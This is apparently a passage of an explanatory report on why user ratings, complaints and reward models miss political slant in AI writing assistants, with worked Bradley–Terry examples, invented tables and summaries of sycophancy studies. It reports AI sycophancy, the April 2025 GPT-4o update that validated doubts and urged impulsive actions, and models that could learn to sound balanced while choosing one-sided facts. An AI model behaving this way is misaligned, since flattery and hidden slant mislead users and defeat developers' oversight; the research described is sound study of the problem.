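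Suppose the teacher finishes her essay on testing with a vague impression that the assistant was helpful. She can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers if the assistant shows her both. She can also edit or delete a suggestion, which the developer can log as a weak sign that she disliked it, or write a complaint. The complaint is the only one of these in which she can say that the assistant was one-sided. The developer can learn from the others that she liked or disliked something, but not why.

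Developers usually then fit a reward model to people's judgements and use its scores to train the assistant, as *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One signal is whether users like a response, and others cover correctness, safety and OpenAI's written rules for the model. Developers also train on artificial examples based on written principles, so user judgements are only part of what shapes an assistant.

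### What the reward model learns

When people choose between two answers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the choices into scores. Each answer has a score, r, and the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

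Comparisons can't reveal a slant that all the candidate answers share, because only the differences between scores count, and adding the same amount to every score leaves those differences unchanged. If both answers about testing leave out family income, the teacher's choice between them gives the developer no information about the omission.

When one answer is slanted and the other is balanced, the slant lowers the first answer's score only if some raters notice it, dislike it and choose the other answer because of it. Suppose the slanted answer also sounds more confident, which is worth half a point to everyone, and that raters who notice the slant take off two points. If a share n of raters notice, the slanted answer wins this often:

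P(slanted preferred) = n × σ(0.5 − 2) + (1 − n) × σ(0.5)

The reward model sees only the combined choices and fits a single difference to them.

| Raters who notice (invented) | Prefer the slanted answer | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | +0.50 |
| 10% | 58% | +0.32 |
| 25% | 51% | +0.05 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.40 |

The reward model penalizes slant only if at least about 28% of raters notice it. Below that, the slanted answer gets the higher score, although nobody in the example likes slant. The threshold is higher if some raters notice the slant and agree with it. Confidence is a realistic choice for the attractive quality because readers in Röttger and colleagues' study tended to see the same writers as both extreme and confident.

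Even a lead of 0.05 can matter, because training favours whichever response scores higher instead of reproducing the 51% to 49% split in people's choices. Many small updates in the same direction can lead the model to regularly give the kind of response that people only slightly preferred.

### Ten thousand sessions

Users can at least mention bias in a complaint, but most complaints of bias may concern sessions that weren't slanted. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are slanted, and users report bias in 25% of the slanted sessions and 15% of the balanced ones. These figures are invented, but the two rates match those of group A, which had a sensitivity (d′) of 0.36 in the first table of this reference.

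| Sessions (invented) | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Balanced | 1,350 | 7,650 | 9,000 |

The developer receives 250 true complaints and 1,350 false ones. Of these 1,600 complaints, 16% come from slanted sessions, compared with 10% of sessions picked at random. Even if users detected slant 54% of the time, as people who discussed a city budget with a partisan chatbot did, false complaints would still outnumber the 540 true ones five to two.

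The total number of complaints is more useful than the individual complaints. If an update doubled the number of slanted sessions to 2,000, the same rates would produce 1,700 complaints instead of 1,600. With 10,000 sessions before and after, that rise is barely distinguishable from chance, but the same percentage rise would be unmistakable with a million. But a news story about AI bias could have the same effect by raising the false-alarm rate from 15% to about 16%. The developer can rule this out by giving the old and new versions to random groups of users at the same time, because the news would affect both groups.

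The example also assumes that everyone who suspects bias reports it. Anthropic says that people who use its thumbs buttons may not be typical users and are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. A series of sensible suggestions that all favour testing doesn't stand out as either.

### The same tilt with a different audience

The number of complaints also depends on who the users are. Suppose 40% of the people who oppose a tilt notice it, compared with 10% of those who sympathize with it. The gap among the social media writers was similar, at 30% to 10%. If 80% of the audience is sympathetic, the share who notice is:

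0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 40% = 16%

If only 20% of the audience is sympathetic, it is:

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 40% = 34%

An assistant with the same slant therefore looks twice as biased to one audience as to the other. If users report bias in 15% of balanced sessions, as in the previous example, the first audience would report bias about as often with a slanted assistant (16%) as with a balanced one (15%).

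Responding to complaints can then make an assistant more slanted. Suppose 80% of its users favour standardized tests. A tilt toward testing draws complaints from 16% of all users, and an equally strong tilt against testing draws complaints from 34%. A developer who fixes the most common complaint will remove the tilt against testing and leave the tilt toward it, so the assistant ends up slanted toward the majority's view.

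A developer can see slant in user ratings only by counting each side's ratings separately. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) did this with 7,434 people who rated AI answers they had no part in writing. Every model it tested except Grok received more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side. A single average of all the ratings would have depended on how many people from each side took part.

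### Agreeable assistants pass as unbiased

An assistant that agrees with every user always has a sympathetic audience. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and tell them they are right. A sycophantic assistant may support gun control with one user and oppose it with the next, so sycophancy isn't quite a slant. But each user still gets a one-sided conversation, and researchers have asked people in several experiments how such conversations seemed to them.

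Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three such experiments with 3,285 people. The first used GPT-4o, and Hedrih (2026) describes its four groups in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot told to affirm their view, one with a chatbot told to question it, and one with a chatbot that had no special instructions. The fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

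People saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. They also preferred the affirming chatbots, which left them more extreme and more certain in their attitudes. They may not have been wrong to call the questioning chatbots biased, since those had instructions to push against the user's views. But the affirming chatbots had instructions to support the user's views, and people didn't count that as bias.

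If people mistake agreement for fairness, they may report bias more often when the assistant is balanced than when it favors their side. Suppose supporters of testing report bias in 10% of sessions slanted toward testing and in 15% of balanced sessions, because those include objections they dislike. A complaint from a supporter would then be weak evidence that the session was balanced rather than slanted toward testing.

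The third experiment separated facts from validation. The affirming chatbots made attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed them mainly for the validation. A thumbs-up probably reflects mainly enjoyment. A developer could therefore remove the validation, see ratings fall and conclude that the problem was solved, while the assistant still chose facts from one side.

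People made a similar mistake when the subject was their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, 800 of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic model again.

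Cheng and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that many participants described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and that participants mentioned objectivity about equally often for the critical model. In the live conversations, the researchers had told one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so each model's verdict was set before the user told the story. Praise for a model's objectivity therefore did not indicate which verdict it had been told to give.

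The experiments had no neutral model, partly because people often interpreted replies meant to be neutral as approval. The results show that people prefer support to criticism, but not that they prefer flattery to balanced advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) added an ordinary assistant to the comparison. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version. On a five-point scale for respect, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any other, and trusted it less than the ordinary one.

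In a separate test, a user kept arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. But a developer who had only people's ratings would have rejected the accuracy-first version and seen no significant difference among the ordinary and sycophantic versions.

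That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who discussed opinions and never saw the factual mistakes. Naveed and Fain also couldn't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or just the way the accuracy-first version contradicted them. If it was the way, a warmer version might have received better ratings without agreeing more.

### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

User ratings seem to have contributed to sycophancy in GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, after OpenAI updated it in April 2025. OpenAI said this sycophancy included flattery and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

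Before its release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. It spent the next two days watching how people used the model, including their feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

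User feedback was therefore a likely cause of the problem and also part of how OpenAI found it. OpenAI doesn't say which signals convinced it, so we can't tell how much the complaints contributed. The trial may have missed what the release revealed partly because OpenAI judged the trial by overall figures, such as the share of thumbs-up ratings and how often people preferred the new version. A few users who find a model disturbing hardly affect these figures, but their complaints can describe exactly what the model did.

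The episode is also weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than it may seem. The update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI was more definite in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

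### Ratings before and after regret

User ratings collected by Anthropic suggest that timing matters. Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. For instance, Claude might tell a user that their partner was "toxic" and write the message ending the relationship.

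Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when a conversation contained signs that the AI had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions, but people who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation favourably.

Part of this reversal follows from how the researchers identified the cases. The signs of distorted judgements and actions often included expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result shows only that people who say a conversation was harmful tend to rate it poorly, not that most people eventually recognize a harmful conversation. The study also had no ratings of alternative responses from Claude, so users may have been responding to something else about these conversations.

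The false beliefs are the closest parallel to slant. A person who regrets sending a message has learned something since, perhaps from the reply. If an assistant has moved the teacher's view of testing by half a point, she will not learn anything similar. She will judge the essay by her new opinion, so it will seem fairer to her than it would have before.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model had picked up the users' preference. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such responses, generated 32 responses to each, and had one of Anthropic's reward models choose the best. Its choices didn't change the share of harmful responses much, so a developer who wanted fewer of them would have to target them directly. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset what users like in the moment.

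### Raters who defend the wrong answer

Developers also pay people to compare AI answers, and could ask them to explain their choices as a check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested such explanations with the method used in choice blindness experiments. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, explaining each choice on a new page right after making it. On four of these pages, the answer shown as their choice was the one they had rejected.

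Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The experiment shows that a good explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference. It doesn't show that 91% of preference data is wrong, because in ordinary data collection nobody swaps the answers and the system records the choice when the rater makes it. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also explained their preferences, and in 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. A developer who read those explanations would conclude that the AI was representing people accurately, although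 readers found its paragraphs more extreme.

Wu also trained reward models on data in which some of the choices were deliberately reversed. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why such errors are hard to spot. If 95% of raters prefer answer A, its score is 2.9 points higher than the other answer's. Reversing 16% of the choices at random lowers the recorded preference to 81% and the lead to 1.4 points. A still scores higher, so a developer who checks only the order of the scores will miss the errors.

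Wu's results look similar. Reversing 16% of the choices halved the average lead for the smaller of two reward models, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger. Reversing 10% lowered the standard accuracy score by only 0.9 percentage points.

Random errors in ratings weaken a preference but don't reverse it unless more than half the choices are wrong. Slant can do more damage, because raters who overlook the same omission and like the same confident tone all err in the same direction. Collecting more of their ratings reinforces the mistake in the reward model. Wu found that reversing choices between answers with similar scores did far more harm than reversing clear ones. Two well-written answers that lean different ways are likely to be close calls for anyone without a strong view.

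### What feedback catches

Feedback is still worth collecting. It is easy to collect because people give it while doing something else, and it covers real use, including subjects that nobody thought to test. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In a written complaint, the user can also explain what went wrong. If a user complains that the assistant never mentions family income, for example, the developer can check whether that's true, whether or not the user is typical.

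User feedback reveals slant best when the slant is open. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) gave people fact-checking chatbots designed to lean left or right, and most people, though far from all, perceived the lean correctly. If we randomly picked one person whose chatbot leaned away from their politics and one whose chatbot leaned toward them, the first would report being politically further from the chatbot about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

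In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could also tell, right after a conversation, whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. They made more mistakes when it had disagreed, possibly because its respectful tone made the disagreement less obvious. A developer who trains an assistant to be polite may therefore receive fewer of the complaints that would have revealed its slant.

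People notice slant against their views more easily than slant that supports them, so complaints protect users best against opposing slant. This protection matters most for users in the minority, as long as the developer doesn't let the majority's approval outweigh their complaints. The GPT-4o episode suggests that feedback can also lead to quick corrections, since OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after completing it.

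### What silence shows

The lack of a complaint about a session tells a developer very little about whether it was slanted. In the invented example, 8,400 of the 10,000 sessions brought no complaint, and 750 of those were slanted. The lack of a complaint therefore lowers the chance that a session was slanted from 10% to about 9%.

A lack of complaints is much better evidence when people would have noticed the slant and objected. If the slant were so blatant and hostile that 90% of the users who encountered it complained, only 100 of the 7,750 sessions without complaints would be slanted, or 1.3%. A developer whose users come from all sides and rarely complain can be fairly confident that the assistant isn't openly insulting any large group of them, but can't conclude that its arguments are balanced.

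Users may stay silent because they noticed nothing, because they liked the slant, or because they didn't bother to report it. Some could not have noticed it, like the students who each wrote a career plan for only one person.

In other cases, every piece of the AI's output is correct, so a user who sees only examples that fit a mistaken guess has no error to report. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as biased selection of the evidence people see. Participants tried to discover a rule about numbers, which was that they had to be even. Those who saw random even numbers found the rule nearly five times as often as those who had help from an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to confirm participants' guesses.

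Developers may also count silence as approval. If the teacher accepts five suggestions in favour of testing without rating any of them, a system that learns from accepted suggestions will record five successes.

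## Ways to improve detection and to measure it

If writers were better at noticing slant, developers could learn more from the absence of complaints. Researchers have tried warning writers, but the writers' opinions still shifted. Writers could try several other methods, but the main co-writing experiments didn't test any of them, so the evidence for each is indirect.

### What a writer can do

The teacher could write down ten reasons about standardized tests, five for and five against, before she turns the assistant on. She could then compare its suggestions with her list and see that they never mention the five reasons against.

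Nobody in these experiments listed their reasons beforehand, and the closest evidence is more about whether AI influenced people than whether they noticed slant. Recording a view beforehand did not stop opinions from shifting in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, or estimates from shifting in Glickman and Sharot's work. Analysts who had already taken a side followed Anthropic's agent less often, but they may have felt more strongly to begin with. Ratings and estimates record only a conclusion. A list of reasons might work better because it also records arguments that an assistant could leave out.

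Marking the text that came from the AI might remind a writer of its source and make her more critical of it, as the experiments on algorithms suggest. But the marks would cover only the suggestions she accepted without changing.

A record of every suggestion, including the rejected ones, would let the user count how many favoured each side. Suppose a slanted assistant favours one side in 86% of its suggestions, as in the social media experiment, and a balanced one favours each side half the time. The next table shows how often two simple counting rules would classify each assistant as slanted.

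| Rule for saying "slanted" | Slanted assistant | Balanced assistant |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 6 suggestions on the same side | 80% | 22% |
| At least 10 of 12 suggestions on the same side | 77% | 4% |

Either rule would do much better than the writers in that experiment, only 10% to 30% of whom called the suggestions unbalanced. The calculation is optimistic because it treats each suggestion as independent of the others and of what the writer has typed. Real autocomplete continues the argument the writer has started, so she would also need to start a few sentences for the other side and count those suggestions.

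Replaying the session is a slower way to see the same record. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that replayed a writing session with the accepted suggestions highlighted and let an interviewer pause or jump to any moment. Each interview took 30 to 45 minutes. Some participants could describe which way the assistant leaned when they saw the replay. But every participant had used an opinionated assistant, and nobody reviewed their writing without the replay, so the study can't show whether replays help people tell a slanted assistant from a balanced one.

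Showing the writer arguments for the other side might do more to reduce the assistant's influence on her opinions. If her opinions shift because the assistant's arguments are the ones she has in mind, she needs other arguments, whether or not she has noticed the slant. But she may think the opposing arguments are the biased ones, as people did with the chatbots that questioned their views. And if a slanted assistant chooses the opposing arguments, it could pick weak ones.

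Rereading is the easiest remedy to try, but the evidence for it is the hardest to apply, because Trouche and colleagues' participants really believed that a stranger had written their arguments. A writer who only pretends that a stranger wrote her essay still knows that it is hers. Waiting before she rereads might make the essay feel less like her own, but she may also forget which ideas came from the AI, so it would help to save the AI's suggestions first.

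A remedy can reduce an assistant's influence without helping writers detect its slant, or help them detect the slant without reducing its influence. Keeping suggestions off until the first draft is finished would probably reduce the assistant's influence on that draft, but it wouldn't help the writer notice the slant. Counting suggestions afterwards could reveal the slant after her opinion has already shifted. An experiment on any of these remedies would need to measure separately whether writers can tell the assistants apart and how far their opinions shift.

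### Who catches an AI's mistakes

The writer could also ask someone else to check, and some people are better at checking than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and said whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, in which four of the values were wrong.

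People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it, and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more of the correct values, so part of their advantage came from being more willing to call a value wrong. Because four of the seven values were wrong, that willingness would slightly raise anyone's accuracy. The researchers measured attitudes in a survey that 1,230 of the participants had taken a week earlier. They couldn't assign attitudes at random, but the pattern remained when they allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

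Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of violations of the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Slant probably resembles the last kind of error, because a checker can't find it by comparing a sentence with a source and has to understand what a fair treatment of the subject would include.

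Beck and colleagues also made half the participants type in the right value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values, correct and incorrect alike. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, a difference that disappeared in the regression analysis. The extra work seems to have made people want more evidence before they objected, without changing how well they could judge. A developer who requires an explanation with every report of bias should expect the same effect. It would be better to accept a report with one click and make the explanation optional. Paying a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

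### Panels that compare answers

A mild slant may be invisible in one session, even to a careful checker. Suppose an assistant favours tests in 60% of its suggestions. A writer who sees six suggestions has a 54% chance of getting at least four that favour tests, but with a balanced assistant the chance would still be 34%. A developer who classifies 1,000 suggestions can estimate the share to within about three percentage points, so the slant would be obvious.

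In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and pooled Americans' judgements of the answers. These Americans had no part in producing the answers and saw them without the models' names. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers head to head.

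Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats saw one in models from seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. By contrast, each group in the hostile media experiment thought the same programmes favoured the other side. The agreement between Democrats and Republicans about the direction is fairly good evidence that the answers leaned left by American standards, because Democrats who call an answer left-leaning are not just objecting to a view they dislike.

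Those standards vary by place. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that Bruinsma and colleagues compared about 148,000 texts on 107 issues with the positions of Sweden's parties and found most models near the middle of Swedish politics. The two studies used different models and questions, but the same answer could easily seem left-leaning in the United States and moderate in Sweden.

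Comparing answers also helps people notice omissions. One model produced an answer in favor of abolishing the death penalty in the United States because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and people saw it as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides, so anyone who read the two answers together would see what the first had left out. Comparison can't reveal an argument that every model omits, though, and users' choices between two answers have the same limit.

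The ranking of models by perceived slant changes quickly, so a panel's ratings from last year are a poor guide to this year's models. In the first study, people saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted. In a later run, which Andrew Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, they saw Grok as the most slanted, and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of five major models. Yet in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Grok was the only model that did not win more approval from liberals. The model versions may have differed, and approving of an answer isn't the same as judging its slant.

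Panels could also reward the appearance of balance. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant, trusted the answers more and rated them more highly. These answers used more words such as "complex" and phrases such as "careful consideration". A model trained on these ratings might learn to sound careful while still choosing facts that favor one side. Hall accepts that people may also see a factual answer as biased, and says surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly.

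### Paired-prompt tests

Developers need tests they can run on every new model. In late 2025, OpenAI published an automated test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, and Anthropic published one in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Both tests vary the politics of a request and use an AI model to grade the answers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, five on each of 100 topics | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics |
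| Variation | From strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording | Requests from two opposing perspectives |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main score | Bias in each answer, from 0 to 1 | Share of pairs with even-handed answers |

OpenAI's grader checks answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The company found little bias in answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount in answers to emotionally worded ones. Strongly worded liberal prompts led to more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

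OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so that figure understates how often the political ones are biased. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If the same share applied to ChatGPT's responses, OpenAI's estimate would allow bias in up to 0.17% of the political ones. That is still very low, but the grader judged the answers one at a time, so it could miss a slant that shows only across many answers.

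Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, such as one for a persuasive essay supporting a Democratic health policy and one for an essay supporting a Republican one. The grader checks whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

A model scores high when it helps both sides equally, even if it gives each side a one-sided text. Only 46% of Opus 4.1's answers acknowledged opposing views, the highest share among the models for which Anthropic gives a figure. A model could also argue equally well for either side on request and still lean one way when not asked to take a side. This may be why Grok 4 scored so well here while Hall's panel saw Grok as the most left-leaning model.

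Hall objects to companies grading themselves, because a model may share the slant it is meant to detect. Anthropic checked its grader against others and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85% of the time. This shows that the models are consistent, but they would also agree if both overlooked the same omission. Hall reports that AI grades often differ from the public's judgement of the same answers.

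### Later tests and long exchanges

The scores have since risen close to the maximum. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that three newer Claude models scored 99% in October 2026. It found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that result. Scores this high make it hard to tell good models apart, though a harder test might still find differences.

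*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan, asks a model to argue for and against each, and compares the tone of the answers as well as their helpfulness. This could catch slanted wording that a check on length and evidence would miss. But true equivalents are hard to find, since a model may write differently about two presidents because they did different things.

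The length of an answer matters too. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun of a Washington Post test that measured the share of the chatbot's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments. Removing a 30-word limit reduced that share to 62%, and also removing the rest of the standing instructions reduced it to 34%. It is hard to present both sides in 30 words. The autocomplete phrases in the testing experiment had about 24 words, so a model that gives balanced answers in a chat window could still be one-sided as an autocomplete.

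Both companies' 2025 tests used short prompts, and Anthropic lists testing only single exchanges as a limitation. In co-writing, each sentence the writer accepts becomes part of the text the assistant uses to produce the next one. If she accepts one argument for tests, the assistant may offer another, and after twenty suggestions she could have a lopsided essay even though a grader would have passed each suggestion. Fisher and colleagues similarly used live conversations because people normally encounter a model's bias over several turns.

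Some tests now cover longer exchanges, but they measure other things. Those in Anthropic's April 2026 update simulate people trying to run influence campaigns. A later Anthropic report on Claude Opus 5 adds tests of election integrity, and *DyMT-ESB* (2026) tests for social bias over several turns. A version for slant could simulate three people writing an essay about tests, one who favours them, one who opposes them and one with mixed views. Each would write the whole essay with the same assistant, and the developer would count the arguments in the suggestions and in the finished texts. The writer with mixed views matters most, because a paired test leaves that person out. Simulated writers might accept more or fewer suggestions than real ones, so the developer would need to check them against real sessions.

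### Measuring how well people detect slant

These tests measure slant in a model. To find out how well a group of users can detect it, researchers need an experiment that crosses two comparisons: slanted with balanced assistants, and writers with outside readers. It could run as follows:

1. Recruit people from the population of interest and ask for their views on several subjects, a few weeks ahead. They consent to use an AI assistant in a study whose full purpose they will learn at the end.
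2. Prepare a balanced assistant and two slanted ones, one for each side. Have raters with mixed politics confirm the difference beforehand.
3. Assign the assistants at random and have everyone write on the same question.
4. Ask each writer, "Did the AI's suggestions favour one side?" and then, "Which side?"
5. Give each text to an outside reader and ask the same questions. Half the readers see only the text, and the other half also see a replay of the suggestions.
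6. Calculate d′ and c separately for the writers and for each group of readers, using the yes-or-no answers. The second question shows how many of the hits came from people who got the direction wrong.
7. Tell everyone which assistant they had, or read about, and let them withdraw their data.

Readers who see only the text show whether the public could detect the assistant's slant in what the writer produced. They are at a disadvantage, since a writer who rejected every slanted suggestion may have left no trace of the slant in the text. Readers who see the replay have nearly the same evidence as the writer, so if they detect slant better than the writer does, it is probably because they didn't write the text.

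Suppose 25% of writers who used a slanted assistant notice the slant, compared with 40% of readers. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen.

| Judges (invented) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Readers, first case | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Readers, second case | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

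In the first case, the readers are better at telling the assistants apart. In the second, they are only more willing to say "slanted", so a developer who replaced writers' reports with readers' reports would get more complaints but not more accurate judgements.

No existing study can separate these cases for co-written text, because none has collected both writers' and outside readers' answers to the same question about slanted and balanced assistants.

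### How many people it takes

The usual formula for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 25% and 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 people per group. Writers and readers each need a slanted and a balanced group, so the total is about 600 people with one kind of reader and 900 with both.

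That is enough to compare hit rates but not sensitivity, because the estimate of d′ is also affected by uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. If the first case in the table were true, a study with 150 people per group would detect the difference in d′ only about 44% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 360 per group. Having each reader judge several texts would save money, but judgements by the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of judgements from different people.

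The result would also apply only to the strength of slant the researchers chose. Slant will be easier to detect in an assistant that favours one side in 90% of its suggestions than in one that does so in 60%. A developer who wants to know how mild a slant must be before users miss it would have to test several strengths, with new groups for each.

### What makes the experiment difficult

Asking people about slant can suggest the idea to them, and they may then watch for it in everything they write afterwards. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking an open question first ("What did you notice about the suggestions?") and by using only each person's first answer. The consent form can also raise suspicion, but it would do so for both the slanted and the balanced assistants, so it should affect the criterion more than the sensitivity.

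Unlike writers, readers know that an AI helped only if someone tells them. Telling them may make them look harder for slant than they would in ordinary life, but a question about the AI's suggestions makes no sense to them unless they know. One solution is to tell half of the readers at the start and the other half only when they reach the question.

Readers' own politics could distort the comparison with writers. If most writers agree with their assistant and most readers oppose it, the readers would notice more slant even if authorship made no difference. Researchers should therefore give each text to two readers, one who shares the writer's earlier view and one who opposes it, and compare the writer mainly with the reader who shares it. This requires twice as many readers as giving each text to one.

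In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, telling people about the bias after they wrote did not undo the shift in their opinions, so even after a debriefing, participants could go home with opinions that the researchers had changed. Researchers could choose subjects on which a small shift does little harm, and end the session with the arguments that the assistant left out. They should also measure opinions again afterwards, because nobody has shown that presenting those arguments would undo the shift.
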